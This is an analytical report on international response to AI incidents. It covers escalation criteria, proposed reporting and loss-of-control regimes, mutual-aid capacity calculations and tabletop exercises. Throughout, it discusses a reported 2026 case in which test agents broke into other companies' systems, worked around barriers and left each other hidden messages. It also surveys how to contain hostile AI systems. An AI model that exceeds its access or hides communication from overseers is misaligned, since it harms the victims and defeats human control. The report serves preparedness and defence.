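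| Network of AI institutes | Consultation | Joint tests and methods |
| G7 code and OECD reporting work | Consultation | Common terms and published information |
| UN scientific panel and AI dialogue | Consultation | Evidence and policy discussion |
| UN cyber directory | Notification | A named official to contact |
| Police contact networks | Assistance | Preserved evidence and technical advice |

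### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A discovery by AI models was an early test of whom governments would warn. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. This was not a control incident, and no one is known to have been harmed, but the weaknesses mattered to every country that used the affected algorithms.

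The US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It also saw no immediate threat. The centre's confidence suggests that the Americans gave British experts enough detail to judge the finding, so they probably consulted Britain as well as notifying it. Britain did not need an AI agreement for this, because the two countries' intelligence agencies have worked together for decades.

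The US may have briefed other governments privately. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had an obvious route through the Five Eyes. The EU as a whole had a less obvious one, because the AI Act's reporting duties probably did not cover a discovery by unreleased models that had apparently hurt nobody. China had no evident channel. Even if the new channel had been running, a secret discovery might not have counted as an incident. The US also had good reason to withhold the details, since a rival government could use them to read other countries' messages. A small country without close intelligence ties to the US would most likely have learned about the weaknesses from the news.

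Such a country could still move its systems to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and on December 2 the US National Security Agency had publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to adopt them faster. Any government could follow the same advice without knowing which older algorithms were at risk, but it wouldn't know which systems to replace first.

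Anthropic had been much more open with a different set of cryptographic results. On November 30, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, and governments everywhere could read them. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the one new attack did not break the US standards, and on December 3 NIST said it remained confident in them. Publication was safer in that case because the attack requires a quantum computer and did not break those standards. Publishing an attack on algorithms in use today might help attackers before anyone had time to switch.

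A compromise would be to tell national CERTs which systems to replace first, without explaining how the attack works. But each additional recipient would increase the chance of a leak, and some governments might want to use the weakness for spying.

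## What response regimes have been proposed, and would their triggers work?

American officials had to decide for themselves which governments to tell about the cryptographic weaknesses, because countries haven't agreed on when an AI incident in one country concerns others. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of questions for deciding this. Other researchers have designed reporting laws, emergency shutdown measures and a registry of response plans. Most of this work covers when to respond and whom to tell, and much less covers who would send help.

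### Eight questions and three outcomes

The team started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept eight. An assessor answers questions based on these criteria in order, stopping early if an answer settles the outcome. The three possible outcomes are an escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which offers other countries information or extra capacity; and no international action.

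1. Was AI a cause? If not, the process ends. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays under review while investigators look for more.
2. Is the incident in scope? Laws often exclude military uses, but the paper proposes no exclusions.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? There are three: an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone took the parameters of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.
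4. Is it part of a pattern? If a related incident happened recently, the assessor adds up the harm from both. "Recently" means about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar kind of use, and 90 for similar behavior in different models.
5. Is the harm severe? The assessor rates it from 1 to 5 in categories such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. A 4 or 5 in any category means escalation.
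6. Does it need action across borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if another country has to help contain it or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading abroad leads to an alert.
7. Has the incident stopped spreading but left irreversible harm with consequences in other countries? If so, it escalates.
8. Was it a near-miss that could have reached level 4, with a weakness that other developers or countries may share? If so, it leads to an alert.

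The third question departs furthest from current law. California's SB 53, for example, counts the theft of a model's parameters as an incident only if someone is hurt as a result. A developer that detects a theft usually can't see what the thief does with the model, so under that rule it might have nothing to report until far too late.

### How ten real incidents fared

Gomez and colleagues tested the questions on ten incidents, then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome changed.

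| Incident | Outcome | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalation | Severe harm |
| xAI's Grok made sexualized images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalation | Spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm from chatbots, with about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showing risk factors | Escalation | Irreversible harm across borders |
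| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalation | Severe combined harm |
| More than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalation | Severe combined harm |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near-miss |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near-miss |
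| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | No action | No confirmed AI role |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets | No action | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user whose violent chats OpenAI's systems had flagged | No action | AI did not cause it |

The variants mostly gave sensible results. The ricin case would have escalated immediately if an AI model had helped the suspect make the poison, and the Moltbook case would have escalated if thieves had used the tokens to move money. The process worked best for a single event in which AI had a clear role.

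It worked worst for harm that builds up slowly. The severity scale has no good category for psychological distress, and it gives no extra weight to harm to children, although nearly 10 percent of the Grok images that one group recovered showed minors in sexual activities. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Grok case escalated because of its severity or because it crossed borders. Chatbot harm is continuous and occurs wherever people use the product, so it would always meet the cross-border test. The paper suggests borrowing a remedy from banking, where some fraud is normal and regulators respond only when losses rise above an agreed level.

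Two of the three decisions to take no action look like mistakes under the paper's own rules. The paper excluded the targeting case as military, though it proposes no military exclusion and would otherwise have given the case the highest severity score of the ten. The ricin plot should probably have stayed under review because the evidence on AI's role was incomplete, and the paper itself raises the idea of a "hold for investigation" status. The time limits could also cause a long campaign to be missed. The Russian operation was visible only as a chain of linked incidents, and a gap longer than the limit would have broken the chain.

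These results are not an accuracy rate, because the team chose the incidents, knew how they had turned out, and made judgments that other assessors might not share. The team recommends exercises with a wider group of participants.

The most relevant part of the sixth question for mutual aid is whether the affected country can cope alone. Nobody can answer this quickly, because countries have not recorded their AI response capacity. In public health, 196 states report every year to the World Health Organization on 15 kinds of capacity, and Gomez and colleagues want a similar form for AI. The completed forms could also serve as the inventory that FEMA recommends, by showing which countries have investigators to lend. But the paper leaves open which institution would decide to escalate and what other countries would then have to do.

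### The Hugging Face intrusion as a worked example

The paper came out in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table applies the paper's questions to the intrusion as of July 16, when Hugging Face announced it, and again as of July 20, when OpenAI recognized the agents as its own.

| Question | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes, though the model is unknown | Yes |
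| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate escalation? | Unclear, because the developer is unknown | Arguable |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | None known | Yes |
| 5. Severe harm? | Probably level 2 or 3 | Probably level 2 or 3 |
| 6. Action across borders? | Unknown | No confirmed harm abroad |
| 7. Irreversible harm abroad? | Probably not | Probably not |
| 8. Serious near-miss? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Alert or escalation | Alert or escalation |

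The outcome depends mainly on how strictly the assessor reads the third question. On July 16 nobody knew who the developer was, so nobody could confirm that it was able to stop the agents. A literal reading of the question calls for immediate escalation. But the operator was also unknown in the case of the agent that attacked a programmer, and the paper's answer was still no because the developer could have intervened.

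Identifying the developer didn't fully settle the question. OpenAI stopped the active tests quickly, but it didn't report the rest of that model family shut down until July 23, and on July 29 it found and stopped one more version. A strict assessor might have kept the incident at the highest level until the end of July.

The answer to the fourth question depends on who gives it, because Hugging Face could have answered only from its own logs, while OpenAI's records contained two earlier events. OpenAI's agents had taken over its Artifactory server on June 26, well within the 30-day limit. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research project had also found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them to set up a repository and a small web relay on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it falls outside the 30-day limit, though it might count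 under the 60-day limit for similar uses.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software was clean, so the actual harm was moderate. The potential harm was much greater, because people in many countries download those models, and agents with administrator access could have altered some of them. Other companies also ran the vulnerable software that OpenAI used. The case therefore fits the eighth question well, and an alert seems the most reasonable outcome. By July 20 foreign governments had little left to contain, but they could have told their own companies what to look for.

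The sixth question could still have changed the outcome, because the rule on confirmed harm in two countries sets no minimum severity. The agents used accounts belonging to customers of several other services, and public reports don't appear to identify the countries where those customers were. If one of them was in Portugal, for example, even slight damage to that customer would have meant an international escalation. Many incidents involving cloud services would meet the same condition.

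An alert could have gone out on July 16, four days before OpenAI made the connection, but only if the process accepted reports from victims. Gomez and colleagues expect reports to come mainly from developers and public databases, but in July the developer found out after everyone else involved.

### Mengesha's free-rider problem

A good trigger is of little use if nobody has funded the response. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies will predictably spend too little on response, because everyone shares the benefits while a few bear the costs. Suppose ten companies face the same risk, and an emergency team would cost $10 million a year and save each company $3 million a year. Together they would gain $20 million a year, but a company that paid for the team alone would lose $7 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

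The small company that first paid to block Conficker's domain names was in this position. The electric utilities avoid the worst of the problem by asking members for very little in advance, but this means no one is guaranteed help.

Mengesha adds that companies avoid firm commitments because publishing their triggers would leave them less room to bargain with regulators and rivals, and because they are unsure what other companies would do. In laboratory games about climate change, players have to pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed.

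The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but gets no further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating when they would act, what they would do, and what money and people they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to look for gaps and overlaps. Access to the plans could be restricted.

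Comparing the plans is probably the most valuable part. OpenAI's plan for July might have read, "If our agent enters another company, we will notify that company." Hugging Face's might have read, "If an unknown agent attacks us, we will ask developers whether it is theirs." A reviewer comparing them could have noticed that OpenAI's plan started only after OpenAI had recognized the agent as its own, and that Hugging Face had no list of people to ask.

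Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments, but companies can file plans that sound impressive and require nothing of them. The proposal therefore includes rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. These would deal with free riding more directly than publication alone. They would also require a regulator that can judge the quality of a plan and decide whether the trigger had been met in a confused emergency. A company could still protect its bond by promising very little.

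### Proposals for national governments

RAND, an American research organization, looked at loss of control in 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and developers had no common framework for the problem and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Their main recommendations were:

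- Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should also improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.
- Developers should write clear escalation procedures and practice them regularly.
- Governments should consider mandatory reporting, and should protect employees who raise concerns.
- Developers should prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible, since ordinary security tools may not be enough.

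Practiced escalation procedures might have led OpenAI to stop the test that its security tool flagged in June 2026, but these recommendations leave others to set the threshold.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers a specific one. Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, modeled the regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

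1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If necessary, the agency coordinates emergency containment.
3. The agency investigates, with access to the model, and can require all relevant developers to fix the weaknesses it finds.

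This trigger doesn't depend on harm, so it can catch near-misses. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent under test reach the open internet. If OpenAI's case had claimed that agents under test could not do this, a report would have been due the next day, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The third phase would also have let the agency warn other developers and make them check their own tests.

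However, Ortega's regime covers only models released to the public, and the model mainly responsible in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 suggest they should. Another weakness is that the developer drafts the claims. Few events would count as incidents under a vague case, while a very detailed one might produce so many reports that the agency missed the urgent ones.

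*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China make two things mandatory: tests for catastrophic risks, and frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. The trigger is therefore a test result, which should come before any emergency. A voluntary Chinese framework already works similarly. Crossing its "yellow lines" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

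Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues fit their proposal to the first two and compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Mengesha objects that American safety policies cover what a company should do about its own model but give little guidance on working with anyone else, and that objection would apply here too. The American policies might still help indirectly. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice now call for something similar, so officials using the planned US–China channel could at least share some terms.

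### Gruetzemacher's classes of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses what to do once an AI system is already out of control, the point at which most of these proposals stop. It covers only catastrophic cases. Some are accidental, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, while in others the AI deliberately works against human control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the trading halts used when a stock market plunges. A hostile system would adapt, so people would have to respond in deliberate steps.

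| Class | Steps against a hostile system | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation, other AI systems as countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks, emergency controls on computing |
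| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting infrastructure links between them |

The July intrusion was far from catastrophic, and the measures that ended it belong in Class 0. The incident doesn't fit neatly into either column. The agents were trying to solve a test and had no known aim of escaping human control, but they worked around the barriers they met, much as an adversary would. An automatic switch that closed one route might only have led them to look for another.

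Gruetzemacher insists that responders remove the threat before they relax containment, and OpenAI's experience supports this. The day after OpenAI restarted its tests on the repaired Artifactory server, agents found a new way to leave each other messages there. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while the first message board was in use. The repairs had closed the old route, but OpenAI was still running agents that may have learned to look for such routes.

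The higher classes need other countries' help. Gruetzemacher calls international coordination essential when an AI system has spread across borders and acknowledges that the alternative is for one country to violate another's sovereignty, but leaves geopolitics outside the framework. Responders would therefore have a list of drastic measures and no agreed way to request them abroad. A government that wanted a foreign data center disconnected within the hour would have to start with its existing diplomatic and police contacts.

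### Smaller institutional proposals from 2026

Several organizations made more modest suggestions in 2026. Microsoft's include contact points and cross-border exercises. These would be cheap, and they would address the most obvious failure in July, when Hugging Face did not know whom to call. Exercises matter because contact lists go out of date, as ICANN discovered when it tried to reach registries about Conficker. But contacts can only pass on a request, and their organization could still refuse it.

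An AI threat fusion center would collect reports from different organizations for analysts to compare. American states set up similar centers for terrorism and crime after the September 11 attacks. Like a CERT, such a center might have linked the two companies' investigations in July if both had reported. It would be less useful for containing an agent unless it could also reach someone with the authority to stop the agent.

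Chatham House, a policy institute in London, favors crisis tools that governments prepare in advance. The default terms in the nuclear assistance treaty are a good precedent. OpenAI published a blueprint, but neither it nor the company's disclosure framework binds other developers.

These ideas mostly complement each other. A fusion center needs contacts, and exercises would show which crisis tools were missing. If governments could start with only one, round-the-clock contacts would probably help soonest, because even a good plan fails if nobody answers the phone.

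### Existing cyber channels or a new AI body?

The main argument for using existing channels is that a victim, such as a hospital, can call its national CERT without knowing whether AI is involved. CERTs also already have staff, legal powers and foreign counterparts. A new body would need years to build all this, and it would recruit from the same small group of experts. China has built on what it had by extending its general four-phase emergency system to AI, and its national CERT helped write the country's main framework on AI safety.

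Gomez and colleagues reply that existing channels catch AI incidents only when they happen to disrupt a network, a bank or a critical service. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together might do great damage without disrupting any of these. Developers, users and victims may also be in three different countries, so each authority sees only part of what happened. Finding a pattern across several developers requires data from all of them, which Gomez and colleagues doubt any single company could collect. They found no arrangement that was at once mandatory, specific to AI and international.

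Defenders of the existing channels could answer that few of the missed cases need an emergency team. Price collusion is a job for competition authorities, and slow psychological harm is one for health and consumer regulators. The incidents that do call for borrowed responders, such as break-ins and agents spreading between servers, are mostly ones CERTs already handle. A CERT could fill the main gap by hiring a few AI specialists and keeping a list of developers' emergency numbers.

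Supporters of a new body can also reasonably reply that a phone number doesn't give a CERT the right to see a developer's records or make the developer check its tests. Ortega's agency would have both powers, at least over released models, and could act on a near-miss before there was any victim to call a CERT. A CERT that sees only the damaged systems and never the model may also learn too little from each incident.

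The two sides are partly discussing different jobs. Victims need one familiar place to call, and the existing CERTs are the obvious choice because they can start work while the cause is still unknown. Investigating models and comparing near-misses from rival developers takes access and expertise that most CERTs lack. That work could start small. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the April paper, suggest combining summary data from several developers, which would improve detection before a full data-sharing system existed. If a separate AI body emerged from this work, it would need direct contact with the CERTs so that someone could match developers' reports with victims' reports.

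## Would help arrive in time if many organizations were hit at once?

Even if a CERT could reach every developer and cloud provider within minutes, and all of them agreed to help, the help might start too late to catch up with an incident that is still growing, or the organizations that promised it might all need help themselves. Two calculations with hypothetical numbers show how this could happen, and past incidents give some idea of how realistic those numbers are.

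### Illustrative calculation: a worm that doubles every six hours

If an AI worm has infected 10 machines and the number doubles every 6 hours, it will have infected 160 after one day (four doublings) and 40,960 after three days (twelve doublings). The number of new infections per hour is always about 11.6 percent of the machines already infected (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 6), or about 18 an hour after one day and about 4,700 an hour after three.

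A mutual aid pool can clean 50 machines an hour, so it gains on the worm only while the worm infects fewer than 50 new machines an hour. The worm passes that rate once about 433 machines are infected, after roughly 33 hours.

| Pool starts after | Machines infected | New infections per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 160 | 18 | All clean about 4 hours later |
| 30 hours | 320 | 37 | All clean about 12 hours later |
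| 36 hours | 640 | 74 | The worm keeps growing |
| 72 hours | 40,960 | 4,700 | The worm keeps growing |

Help that arrives after 30 hours can finish the cleanup in half a day, but a further six-hour delay makes it fail. A bigger pool that could clean 100 machines an hour would allow only one more doubling, or six more hours for help to arrive. A country that waited the full 48 hours for an answer from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve would need a pool about six times as large as the original one.

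The calculation ignores the fact that a real worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and so has the worm infecting 2.7 billion within a week. On the other hand, it also ignores that a cleaned machine may catch the worm again if nobody has fixed the weakness. The 33 hours also start with the first 10 infections, which probably nobody notices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been active for about two days before they first took data from Hugging Face's production systems.

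The most important omission is that responders can slow the worm everywhere at once instead of cleaning machines one at a time. A provider can cut off the accounts the worm depends on, or a software maker can send out a fix that installs itself.

### Illustrative calculation: a pool of twenty members

Suppose 20 organizations each employ 5 response teams, but any one hit by an incident would need 15. Together they have 100 teams, enough to help six victims at once. If each member has a 5 percent chance of an incident in any given month, and the incidents are independent, there will be an average of one victim a month. The chance of seven or more in the same month, which would exceed the pool's capacity, is about 1 in 30,000.

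Suppose instead that each month there is a 5 percent chance of a common-cause incident that hits all twenty members, perhaps through a shared cloud provider. Each member's own risk is still 5 percent, so a member that looked only at its own record would see no difference. But the pool now has a 1 in 20 chance of running short each month, because the victims would need 300 teams and only 100 exist. No member would have teams to lend, since each has five and needs 15. The pool could fully help six members and leave the other fourteen with ten teams between them, or every member could keep its own teams and take about three times as long to recover.

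The pool can also fail in less extreme cases if its members are cautious. If every unaffected member keeps three of its five teams at home, four victims are enough to cause a shortage. If incidents are independent, the chance of a shortage is then about 1 in 60 each month.

This calculation treats every team as equally useful and every victim as equally damaged. It leaves out security firms and government responders, although a common-cause incident might keep them busy too. It also assumes that twenty victims need twenty separate repairs, but if they all share the same weakness, the first team to find a fix can send it to everyone. Help that can be copied, such as a software fix or a decryption tool, is therefore far more valuable in a common-cause incident, when few organizations can spare people.

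### What happened in WannaCry, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on May 12, 2017. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries over the weekend. About seven hours after it started, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address found in its code. The worm checked that address before it ran and stopped if it got an answer, so registering the address stopped most new infections.

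If WannaCry had grown from 10 machines to 200,000 in those seven hours, it would have doubled about every half hour. This is a rough estimate, since some of the infections came later. At that speed, a pool that cleaned 50 machines an hour would have had to start within 55 minutes to keep up. No known mutual aid scheme could do that reliably. Hutchins succeeded because every copy of the worm had the same weakness, which cost little to exploit.

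WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and the health service's emergency response lasted a week. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, later found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it with local organizations. As a result, it was unclear at first who should lead. Staff at some hospitals lost email and used their own phones and WhatsApp instead.

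NotPetya, a destructive program, spread differently. On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers sent it out through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It entered many companies' networks at about the same time, then moved through each one using stolen passwords and the flaw that WannaCry had used. It brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The shipping company Maersk, which had an office in Ukraine, had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

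Maersk finished rebuilding its machines in ten days with a lot of outside help. It averaged about 200 machines an hour around the clock, so 50 an hour seems reasonable for a well-organized pool. But Maersk's machines had stopped spreading anything by the time it rebuilt them, so a pool might have shortened the recovery but not prevented the damage.

Maersk's backups failed in much the same way as the pool of twenty. The company had about 150 servers with copies of its directory of users and permissions. Each was supposed to replace any other that broke, which protected Maersk against independent failures but gave it almost no protection against a common cause. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut.

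The largest of the three incidents was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed someone to repair them by hand. The damage was complete before anyone could have organized help to contain it.

The recovery was still fairly quick. CrowdStrike published instructions the same day, Microsoft released a repair tool soon afterward, and the victims' own staff did most of the work. Six days after the faulty update, more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than other American airlines and canceled around 7,000 flights over five days. But the repair was unusually simple because the same steps worked on nearly every machine and no one was trying to undo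 them, whereas an AI agent could change its methods after each fix.

### How fast are AI-enabled attacks?

CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they broke into to a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. The report also found that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89 percent. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a time of 22 seconds for one criminal group to pass its access to another.

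None of these figures is a doubling time. An intruder who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes may then stop to steal files, and may never enter another organization. The 29-minute average covers all the cybercrime CrowdStrike saw, whether or not the attackers used AI. Both CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell protection against such attacks. Comparisons between years need care because CrowdStrike's August report was the first in its series to count automated attacks as well as those where a person typed the commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

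The data show that a victim may have less than half an hour before an intruder reaches a second machine. No outside team could join in that time unless it already had access, so the first response has to be local and probably automatic. Mutual aid would be more useful in the hours and days that follow.

A fix may also be unavailable when an attack begins. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which summarizes investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its fix comes out. Attackers may also move quickly after a fix or a working demonstration is released. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration. Helpers responding to WannaCry could tell everyone to install an existing fix, but in an AI-enabled attack on an unknown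 flaw, they might first have to write one.

There appears to be no public measurement of how fast an AI-enabled attack spreads from one organization to the next. The results of the worm calculation depend heavily on that speed:

| Doubling time | Comparable case | Latest start for a pool that cleans 50 machines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | WannaCry, roughly | 55 minutes |
| 3 hours | None | 13 hours |
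| 6 hours | The original calculation | 33 hours |
| 3 days | A slow AI worm on household devices | 27 days |

Many current arrangements could respond in time to a worm that spread as slowly as Zhou and Freeman expect one to spread on household devices, but they would have little chance of doing so if it spread as fast as WannaCry.

### Can AI speed up the responders as much?

AI can make parts of the response much faster, as it did when Hugging Face's staff analyzed their logs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that AI could let defenders find weaknesses, assess attacks and repair systems at machine speed, but only if governments and companies deliberately give them the tools.

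Even a large gain in capacity may not make up for a faster attack. Suppose AI lets the pool clean 200 machines an hour instead of 50, while the worm doubles every 3 hours instead of 6. The latest useful start falls from 33 hours to about 19, because the extra capacity allows only a few more doublings and each doubling now takes half as long. To keep the original 33 hours, the pool would have to clean more than 4,000 machines an hour, over 80 times its original rate.

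AI would therefore help most by detecting the incident sooner or finding a fix that works for everyone. Besides the analysis, someone also has to test a repair, approve it and sometimes go to the machine in person.

Armed forces have started to practice with such tools. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that NATO operators built and used AI agents during an exercise in November 2026 with OpenAI's help. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the US Army planned to begin testing two sets of agentic tools after an exercise in April. Army Cyber Command hoped to try new tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days. That is fast for military purchasing, but no public results yet show how much the tools speed up a real response.

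### If responders depend on the affected model or cloud

If AI made each of the pool's 100 teams three times as productive, they could do the work of 300, which is what a common-cause incident hitting all twenty members would require. But if most of the teams use the same model and that model caused the incident, its developer may have to switch it off. The pool would then drop back to the work of 100 teams when it needed 300. The members might not have known about this weakness, since a list of teams doesn't show that they share an AI supplier.

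A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the incident, as happened with the June 2026 export controls. The same month, the news site Nextgov reported that parts of the US National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during a dispute over whether the company was a safe supplier. A foreign CERT can hardly count on keeping its access if a US intelligence agency can lose it this way.

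The Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French nonprofit, says most governments face threats from technology developed abroad and depend on that same technology, and on the goodwill of its developers, to understand the threats and defend themselves. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, urge the EU to invest in its own AI defenses and rely less on American frontier models. This would take years. Until then, the obvious fallback is an open-weight model on the response team's own computers, though it would probably be weaker than the best closed models.

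Cloud services create a similar dependence. On October 20, 2025, a failure in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted many unrelated services for much of a day, including the encrypted messaging app Signal. A pool whose members had agreed to coordinate over Signal would have needed another way to talk. A cloud outage could also make contact lists, passwords and forensic tools unreachable. Members can reduce the risk cheaply by printing the contact list and keeping copies of the tools with a second provider, but they also need to practice using these backups.

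### What AI incident exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency and decide what they would do. Several exercises have dealt with AI since 2024, although the organizers have not always published what they learned.

| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 experts from governments and 15 companies | An attack on an AI system | The scenario, but no report on the findings |
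| CISA, second exercise | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Unpublished | The playbook it tested |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Attendees at a Washington symposium | A possible loss of control at a frontier developer | A short summary |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 50 places across four sessions, for officials, former officials and analysts | AI agents spreading worldwide | A full report |
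| US Army, April 2026 | More than a dozen companies and military leaders | Constant cyberattacks during an Indo-Pacific crisis | Officials' remarks to reporters |
| RAND Europe, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals using a state-backed AI model | Findings |
| National Level Exercise, 2026–27 | US agencies, Colorado and large companies | Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | None; the government does not release results |

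CISA's first AI exercise lasted four hours and took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, and CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* also lists several foreign cyber agencies. CISA later published the scenario. In Alston Privacy's summary, attackers used AI to write deceptive emails and tricked an employee into downloading a malicious AI model. CISA's definition of an incident, quoted in SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, centers on events that endanger an AI system, other systems connected to it or the information they hold. An AI agent that attacked another company while working normally would fit this definition poorly.

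Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to call in an AI incident. Two years later, Hugging Face still didn't know whom to call, so any contacts made in the exercise had not reached this victim. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the goals of both exercises and offers the first scenario, but doesn't describe what went wrong in either. CISA publishes such accounts for some conventional exercises, including its *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), which also lists the participants. A similar report on the AI exercises would let companies that didn't take part learn from them.

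RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a self-propagating agent. RAND ran it four times, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

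The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help in closing networks if a rogue agent had done it. They could hardly do both, so they asked for ways to identify the source quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. A mutual aid agreement could likewise begin with actions that don't depend on the cause.

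The players thought the government had little ability to shut down particular machines. They would have needed help from the companies that made and ran those machines, some of which were abroad. They also wanted a response plan, backups for essential services and a private channel to China, and one group worried that the agents had compromised ordinary communications. Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to be extreme, and the sessions lasted only two hours, so the results are weak evidence of how likely such an event is but better evidence of what experienced officials think is missing.

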